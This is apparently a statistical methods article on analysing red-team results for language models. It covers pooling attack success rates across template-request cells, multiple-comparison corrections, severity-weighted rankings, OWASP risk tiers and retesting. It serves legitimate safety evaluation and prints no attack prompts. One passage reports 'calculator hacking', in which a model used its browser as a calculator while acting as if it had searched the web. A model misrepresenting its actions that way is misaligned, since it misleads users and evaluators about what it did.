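The correlations, which are corrected for sampling noise, suggest that a team can rely heavily on an older model's results if the new model has the same pretraining run and similar safety training. For a new pretraining run, the correlation is 0.811, so old results are still useful, but as a wide prior. When one template led another by 10 to 20 points on one model, the ranking reversed 25% of the time on another pretraining run on the same data, compared with 2% after a change in the order of safety training.

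Some parts of a red-team result carry over between models better than others. For 1,212 prompts that combined 91 attack templates with 300 harmful requests, Chang and colleagues removed the average effect of each template and each request from the results. The remainder, which was specific to each combination, correlated at only 0.42 between pretraining runs but at nearly 0.95 between models from the same run. A regression that uses data from another pretraining run should therefore rely more on that run's attack and request effects than on the interactions between them, where an isolated weak spot would appear.

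How often a model broke, as opposed to which prompts broke it, depended more on the pretraining data. The data explained an estimated 49% of the variance in average success rates, the pretraining run 32% and the order of safety training 19%. The intervals are wide, from 12% to 70% for the data and 16% to 59% for the run. With a different judge, the data's share fell to 23% and the run's rose to 49%, so it isn't clear which of the two explains more.

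The main judge counted too many responses as successful attacks. In a sample of 383 responses, weighted to represent all the models, it counted 55% as successful, while two of the authors counted 30%. Chang and colleagues corrected the average rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, calculated for each of two prompt sources. This lowered the average success rate from 52.8% to 27.8% and hardly changed the variance shares. They had too few labels to correct each model or prompt separately.

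They left the correlations uncorrected and checked them against 1,200 human-labelled responses from four models. Same-run pairs still correlated more closely than other pairs. The difference was 0.156 with human labels (interval 0.036 to 0.294), compared with 0.203 with the judge's labels. The judge is therefore unlikely to have created the difference, though it may have exaggerated it. It is less certain whether much larger models behave the same way.

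### Letting new trials decide

A team can test whether pooling suits its own table. It estimates every cell from some of the trials in three ways (raw, fully pooled and partially pooled) and uses each set of estimates to predict the remaining trials. If a cell has $s$ successes in $n$ held-out trials, the log-loss of a predicted rate $\hat p$ is

$$-\frac{1}{n}\big[s\ln\hat p+(n-s)\ln(1-\hat p)\big]$$

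A lower loss is better. A prediction of 0% has an infinite loss if even one held-out trial succeeds, so the team first adds half a success and half a failure to each raw count.

If the true rates follow the earlier beta prior and each cell has five trials for estimation, the expected log-loss is 0.437 for the raw rates, 0.423 for full pooling and 0.409 for partial pooling. One new independent trial in each of 576 cells would put partial pooling ahead of full pooling by about two standard errors, despite the small gap in log-loss.

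The average loss across all cells can't show whether pooling hides a weak spot in one of them. For the cell with a true rate of 60% and four successes in five, the expected loss is 0.785 with the pooled estimate and 0.727 with the raw rate, but averaging over 576 cells shrinks that difference to 0.0001. The team should therefore also separately score the cells that looked worst in the first set of trials. About seven cells would have at least four successes in five. If the team runs ten new trials in each, their combined success rate should be about 37% if the prior is right, give or take 7 points. A rate near 60% would be strong evidence that pooling is hiding weak spots.

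Held-out scores are better for comparing methods than for judging how accurate the best one is, because the held-out rates are noisy too. Kawano and colleagues derived a cross-validation score that subtracts this noise. It also removes a bias towards estimates close to the raw rates, which arises because all the held-out parts come from the same sample. They tested the score on users' ratings of chatbot responses, split into 63 groups. Ordinary cross-validation chose estimates about as good as those the new score chose, but overstated their error several times over.

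### A forecast scored after release

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI scored category rates this way in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real conversations with an earlier model, had the unreleased GPT-5.4 write the next response, and measured how often it misbehaved in 20 categories. After the release, they compared these forecasts with the rates in about 700,000 responses from real use. The study covers ordinary use rather than attacks, but a red team could score cell estimates the same way.

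They preregistered the categories, the scoring rule (log-loss) and the tests. One rival forecast was that each category's rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They compared this forecast with the simulation by averaging the differences in loss over the 20 categories and using a sign-flip test. If neither method is better, each difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the test recalculates the average for all $2^{20}$ combinations of signs. The p-value is the share of those averages that favour the simulation at least as much as the observed average does.

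Overall, the simulation didn't forecast the new rates better than the previous rates did. It had a lower loss in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher (p = 0.66). Its proportional error was smaller in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. This is a good reason to include old rates as a baseline when testing cell estimates, since they are hard to beat when little has changed. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2.

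Log-loss also gives common behaviours much more weight than rare ones. Harassment occurred 63 times per 100,000 responses and self-harm about four, and the difference between the two forecasts counted about 55 times as much for harassment as for self-harm. A red team that cares most about a rare but severe category should score it separately or set weights in advance.

The preregistration also shows how hard it is to avoid late changes to such a test. Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts before the release, then improved the simulation and registered new ones afterwards, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After looking, they found that they had entered one old rate as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, an error that had favoured their method. They also corrected a second rival forecast, based on prompts that had caused trouble before. The simulation still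 beat that rival (p = 0.047), but they don't treat the result as confirmatory. A red team can reduce the risk of late corrections by checking and freezing its own forecasts, the rival estimates and the scoring code before it runs the new trials.

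## Choosing which cells to act on

A developer with time to repair five cells can spend a week on one that was never weak, or leave a real weakness open because its measured attack success rate looked ordinary. People who correct for multiple tests mostly want to avoid the first mistake, while security testers mostly want to avoid the second. Which mistake is worse depends on what the team will do with the list of cells.

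### Do pooled estimates need correcting?

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, argue that a team that pools its estimates usually doesn't need a correction as well. A correction leaves each estimate where it is and widens its interval. A multilevel model moves the estimates towards each other, which pulls in the chance extremes. If two groups each have sampling error $\sigma$ and the true values have standard deviation $\tau$, pooling multiplies the z-score for the difference between them by

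$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2/\tau^2}}$$

This factor is close to zero when the groups hardly differ, so almost nothing reaches significance, and close to one when they differ a lot, so pooling changes little. With ten trials per cell and the earlier prior, which is equivalent to ten trials, $\sigma$ and $\tau$ are about equal and the factor is 0.71.

They tested this on simulated data modelled on a study of exam coaching in eight schools, where the true effects varied little. Each of 1,000 runs compared all 28 pairs of schools. Without pooling, 7% of comparisons were significant, and only 63% of those had the right sign. With pooling, 0.5% were significant, and 89% of those had the right sign. At least one significant difference appeared in 47% of runs without pooling and in 5% with it. The simulation may favour pooling because it drew the true effects from a normal distribution, as the multilevel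 model assumes.

Luettgau and colleagues take the same position for HiBayES, writing that no adjustment is needed because a single regression estimates all the parameters simultaneously. That reason is incomplete, since a regression with a separate fixed coefficient for every cell also estimates everything at once but doesn't protect against cells that look extreme by chance. The protection comes from the distribution that the cells share, so it depends on that distribution being about right.

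Yekutieli (2008), in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, shows how much the prior matters after selection. He simulated 100,000 quantities, each measured once with error, and selected the 932 most striking results. With the correct prior, the 95% intervals contained the true value for 95.3% of the selected quantities. With a flat prior, which does no pooling, they contained it for only 65.4% of the selected quantities, but for 95.1% of all 100,000. The statistician Philip Dawid had argued that selection shouldn't affect a Bayesian analysis, because the analysis already takes all the data into account. According to *Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020), Dawid blamed the apparent failures of this argument on poorly chosen priors.

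Real priors are never exactly right. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) took 167 experiments that Meta had run twice and checked how well estimates from the first run predicted the second. Shrinking every result by the same rule reduced the average error by 12%, and a version that shrinks extreme results less reduced it by 21%. In their simulations, ordinary shrinkage did worse than the raw estimates when the true effects had very heavy tails. They also warn that estimates still need adjusting for selection if somebody tests one change repeatedly and analyses only the runs that passed. A red team would need the same adjustment if it reran a cell several times and kept only the worst run.

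Pooling protects against false findings on average over cells that come from the assumed prior, but it does not guarantee a false discovery rate. *Why multiple hypothesis test corrections provide poor control of false positives* (2021) favours shrinkage but says that nobody can determine shrinkage's false positive rate precisely in advance. *Robust Bayesian FDR Control using Bayes Factors* (2013) points out that p-value methods need only a correct description of the cells with no real weakness, while Bayesian methods also need a reasonable description of the weak ones. Wen (2018) proves in *A Unified View of False Discovery Rate Control* that the two approaches can reach equivalent control in large samples when the model is right.

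### One table, two lists

Suppose a team runs ten trials in each of 60 cells and wants to list those with true rates above 15%. The table below shows a made-up but typical result for true rates that follow the earlier prior. The team uses a prior worth about ten trials, which it estimates from the spread of the observed rates.

The team makes one list with the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at a false discovery rate of 10%. For the other, it calculates the probability that each cell's attack success rate is above 15%, then adds cells from most to least probable as long as the average chance of a false entry stays at or below 10%.

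| Successes in 10 | Cells | Probability that the true rate is above 15% | Benjamini-Hochberg | Pooled list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 46 | 11% to 57% | No | No |
| 3 | 7 | 78% | No | No |
| 4 | 4 | 91% | No | Yes |
| 5 | 2 | 97% | No | Yes |
| 6 | 1 | 99% | Yes | Yes |

Both methods list the cell with six successes and leave out those with three or fewer. They differ on the six cells with four or five successes, all of which Benjamini-Hochberg leaves out. If the prior is right, the expected number of those six cells with true success rates above 15% is between five and six.

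Now suppose the prior came from an older model, and every cell for the new model has a true rate of 15%. The pooled list would again include every cell with at least four successes, like the uncorrected 5% test in the section on false findings, so it would nearly always contain false entries. Benjamini-Hochberg would rarely list any cells. Estimating the prior from the new model's table would usually prevent the false entries, because the estimates shrink heavily toward the overall rate when the cells vary no more than chance would produce.

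Gelman and colleagues do accept a correction in one of their examples, a claim that attractive parents have more daughters. True differences in sex ratios are tiny, and the data allowed about 20 comparisons. A red team is in a similar position if it expects nearly all its cells to be equally safe. Otherwise, the pooled list is better for choosing what to look at next, while a public claim is better supported by a corrected test on new trials.

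### From rates to losses

Neither list takes account of how much harm a success would do. A simple way to include it is to calculate an expected loss for each cell:

$$\text{expected loss} = \text{severity} \times \text{exposure} \times \hat p$$

Severity is the harm from one successful attack relative to other harms, exposure is how often people are likely to try it, and $\hat p$ is the pooled estimate of the success rate. The next table shows the calculation for three cells with equal exposure, using the same prior as before (a mean of 15%, worth ten trials).

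| Cell | Result | Raw rate | Pooled estimate | Severity | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 0 of 5 | 0% | 10% | 100 | 10 |
| Fraud | 8 of 40 | 20% | 19% | 10 | 1.9 |
| Insults | 5 of 10 | 50% | 32.5% | 1 | 0.325 |

The raw rates put insults first and weapons last, and expected loss reverses the order. But the team has nothing to repair in the weapons cell, because no attack there has worked. The 95% interval for its true rate runs from about 1% to 29%, and the 10% estimate is above zero only because of the prior. The team should test that cell further before anybody changes the model. Of the two cells with known successes, the team should look at fraud first.

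The weapons cell's rank also depends on whether the prior is appropriate for it. If weapons requests have their own safeguard and similar cells average a 2% success rate, a prior weighted as ten trials gives an estimate of 1.3% and an expected loss of 1.3, which is lower than the fraud cell's.

Exposure can also change the ranking. If people tried to get insults 40 times as often as help with weapons, the expected loss for insults would rise to 13. But if attackers retry, severity matters more. With 50 independent attempts at each cell's success rate, the chance of at least one success is about 90% for weapons and nearly 100% for the other two cells, so the ranking follows severity almost entirely.

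### Severity is a value judgement

No experiment can establish that help with a weapon is 100 times as bad as an insult. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) uses a much narrower scale, with weights of 1/3, 2/3 and 1 for low, medium and high severity, but applies it to responses about finance, not to different kinds of harm. If a red team used those weights for the three cells, the expected losses would be 0.13 for fraud, 0.11 for insults and 0.10 for weapons, so the weapons cell would rank last.

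The team can avoid much of the argument over severity weights by working out when the ranking of cells would change. The weapons cell stays first as long as its severity is more than 1.9 times that of fraud and 3.25 times that of insults. People who can't agree on a weight of 100 may well agree that weapons clears both thresholds.

People agree more about the order of harms than about their size. In *DisaBench* (2026), a study of harms to disabled people, four raters' median harm scores for prompts ranged from 2 to 4, yet their rankings of the harm categories were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.99. *AI Harmonics* (2025) argues for using only the order, because the distance between financial and physical harm, for example, may have no meaningful numerical value. The order is enough when one cell has both the higher severity and the higher rate, but it can't rank these three cells,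 where the more severe harms have lower rates.

Judgements of harm vary between groups of people. *PluriHarms* (2026) found that raters with more exposure to online toxicity gave higher harm ratings, while men and more educated or more liberal raters gave lower ones. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) notes that some subjectivity remains even in the two established security scoring methods it uses, the OWASP Risk Rating and CVSS.

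A combined score can also hide its components. The score from Dimino and colleagues adds points for safe answers and subtracts them for harmful ones, so good behaviour on some prompts can offset a serious disclosure on another. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) multiplies likelihood by impact and takes the likelihood from the most plausible attack path. This is sensible when experts supply the likelihoods, but taking the highest rate from sparse cells would bring back the winner's curse. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* recommends reporting compliance, severity and attack cost separately. A team can do this and still sort by expected loss, if it reports the components alongside the product.

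### The chance of exceeding a limit

Expected loss uses only the average of a cell's plausible rates. If the developer's policy sets a limit on the rate, the probability that the true rate exceeds that limit is more useful.

| Cell | Pooled estimate | Probability above 15% | Probability above 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons, 0 of 5 | 10% | 22% | 2% |
| Fraud, 8 of 40 | 19% | 75% | 3% |
| Insults, 5 of 10 | 32.5% | 97% | 57% |

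Ranking cells by their chance of being above 30% can give a different order from ranking them by their estimates. A cell with two successes in ten attempts has an estimate of 17.5%, lower than fraud's 19%. But its chance of being above 30% is 8%, more than twice fraud's, because it has been tested less.

Gu and Koenker (2020), in *Invidious Comparisons*, study this kind of ranking and show how the cost of each mistake sets the cut-off. If a false alarm costs $C_F$ and a missed weakness costs $C_M$, the team should act when the probability is at least

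$$\frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

When the action is to run more trials, a false alarm does little harm. If missing a weapons weakness is 100 times worse than a false alarm, the cut-off probability is about 1%, and the weapons cell qualifies at 22%. When the action is to tell the public that a cell exceeds the 15% limit, a false claim might be nine times worse than a missed one. The cut-off is then 90%, and only the insults cell qualifies. The same probabilities can therefore justify testing many more cells than they justify making public claims about.

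Yekutieli describes a similar rule from genetics, where wrongly declaring a gene active wastes one follow-up experiment and the loss from missing an active gene grows with the size of its effect. Retesting a red-team cell also takes little effort, and the harm from a missed weakness grows with its attack success rate.

A good cut-off can't make up for poor data. Gu and Koenker considered picking the top tenth of a group when measurement error is as large as the real differences. Even with a rule based on the exact true distribution, a selected unit had no better than about even odds of belonging in the top tenth. With ten trials per cell, measurement error is roughly that large relative to the real differences between cells.

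More accurate estimates don't necessarily lead to better choices. In *Compound Selection Decisions*, Chen, Lei and colleagues (2025) score a selection rule by the total net benefit of what it selects, and estimate that score without relying on the prior. A red team could compare rules for choosing repairs this way. However, the method assumes roughly normal errors of known size, so it would suit cells with a hundred trials better than cells with five.

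### Ranks and tiers

Ranking cells from 1 to 60 implies more precision than the data have. To see how uncertain a rank is, the team can draw a plausible true rate for every cell from the fitted model, rank the cells, and repeat this thousands of times. With severities of 100, 10 and 1, the weapons cell has the highest loss in about 91% of draws, the second highest in about 8% and the lowest in under 1%. These percentages reflect uncertainty about the rates, but not about the weights or the prior.

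Many cells have rank distributions that overlap heavily, and it makes sense to group those into tiers. *A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2023) develops a method for this and applies it to 97 large US employers, using an experiment that sent each one up to 1,000 fictitious job applications. The method penalizes putting two employers in the wrong order four times as much as it rewards ordering them correctly. For a single pair, this means ranking one above the other only with at least 80% confidence and otherwise calling it a tie. With industry included in the model, the method produced four grades, which explained 47% of the variation in racial contact gaps. About 5% of pairs were expected to be in the wrong order.

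By the same 80% rule, two red-team cells with three and five successes in ten would be tied, because the probability under the model that the second is weaker is only about 77%. With three and six successes, that probability would be about 86%, enough to separate the cells. A full set of tiers also has to be consistent across all pairs of cells.

### The OWASP ranking

OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes a list of the ten most important risks for applications built on language models, with the latest edition released in August 2026. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) compares the expert ranking behind that edition with public incident records. Both authors help lead the OWASP project, but their analysis is not an official OWASP document.

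The expert ranking came from a survey of about 29 practitioners. For the incident ranking, three language models sorted 6,639 incidents into categories, and a Bayesian model corrected the counts for their classification errors. The two rankings agreed only weakly, with a kappa of 0.20 and a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57. Prompt injection ranked first in the expert survey but 12th of 20 by incidents. Misinformation ranked 13th in the survey and second by incidents.

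Lambros and Wilson then combined the two rankings, weighting the vote 75% and the incidents 25%. In 16,000 draws, prompt injection reached the top three 99% of the time and disclosure of sensitive information 95%. They report these as a leading pair because two ways of combining the rankings put different risks first. Three risks form a tied middle tier: excessive agency (giving a system too much power to act), supply chain weaknesses, and poisoned data or models. The other five form a tail. Four of them reached the top five in fewer than one draw in 20, and the analysis doesn't rank the risks within the tail. The published list follows the same tiers but gives every risk a position.

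The tiers are a sensible way to present such uncertain ranks. The 99% comes mainly from the experts ranking prompt injection first and from the decision to give their vote three quarters of the weight. The draws don't vary that weight, so the 99% is not strong evidence that prompt injection causes the most harm. Lambros and Wilson also call the expert ranking robust because relabelling the incidents with four frontier classifiers didn't change the result, but that check tests the incident ranking and can't validate the experts' opinions. A red team that combines measured rates with expert severity scores should try several weights and report which tiers stay the same.

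### Where to spend the next trials

Suppose the team can run 30 more trials across the three cells. Running ten in each is simple, doesn't rely on the prior, and keeps every cell under observation. But it uses most of the trials on cells where the answer may already be clear.

Allocating by uncertainty would favour insults, because its plausible rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, compared with 7.5 for weapons and 5.5 for fraud. This allocation reduces the error of the estimates, but a more precise rate for insults may not matter.

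Searching for failures would probably also favour insults. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) presents a testing system from Microsoft Research that uses Thompson sampling to help choose which risk category to test next. In its basic form, Thompson sampling draws a plausible failure rate for each category and tests the one with the highest draw. Weak categories therefore get more tests, and uncertain ones still get some. On every model that had a baseline for comparison, the system found more failures than replaying fixed prompts did. Zhang and colleagues stress that the resulting rates don't estimate how often failures occur in deployment, because the system deliberately concentrates on weaknesses and adapts its prompts to them.

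If the aim is a good decision, trials should go where they could change it. Say the team repairs any cell whose estimated rate is above 15%. Fraud, at 19%, and insults, at 32.5%, are over the limit, and ten more trials couldn't bring either below it even if every attack failed. The weapons cell is at 10%, and three or more successes in ten new trials would put it over. The model gives that an 11% chance. For severity $w$, limit $c$, current estimate $\hat p$ and updated estimate $\hat p_{\text{new}}$, the expected value of the new trials is

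$$w\,\Big\{\mathrm{E}\big[\max(\hat p_{\text{new}}-c,\,0)\big]-\max(\hat p-c,\,0)\Big\}$$

This assumes that a repair is worth making exactly when the rate is above $c$. The value of ten trials is about 0.6 for weapons and zero for the other two cells, so all 30 trials should go to weapons.

The calculation can mislead if the batch is too small. Ten failed attacks can't bring the fraud estimate below the limit, but 14 in a row would. If the limit for weapons were 5%, the estimate for that cell would already be above it, and it would take 16 straight failures to bring it below. The team should therefore compare several batch sizes. It should also keep some trials for randomly chosen cells, because the calculation depends on a prior that may be wrong about the cell that matters most.

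### Confirming a weakness or a repair

Before the team calls a cell weak, it should run new trials there and judge the cell on those alone, because it chose the cell partly on the basis of the earlier results. The new trials should use new base prompts if the claim is about a whole harm category, and a person should check the successes.

With a limit of 15% and 30 independent new trials, nine or more successes in a single cell would be convincing evidence that its true rate is above the limit, since a cell exactly at the limit reaches nine less than 3% of the time. If the true rate for insults is 32.5%, that cell would reach nine about 70% of the time. A team that retests several cells together needs a stricter cut-off, as described in the section on false findings.

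A team needs new evidence to declare a cell fixed, because a drop from the rate that got the cell selected may be regression to the mean. The patched model should show at most one success in 30 new trials, which would happen less than 5% of the time if its rate were still 15%. As described earlier, the unpatched model should get the same new prompts. A patch that lowered the true rate to 5% would pass this test only 55% of the time, compared with 82% for a test that allows up to four successes in 60 trials. A cell with two to eight successes in 30 trials is neither confirmed as weak nor shown to be fixed, so the team should report it as undecided until it has run more trials.
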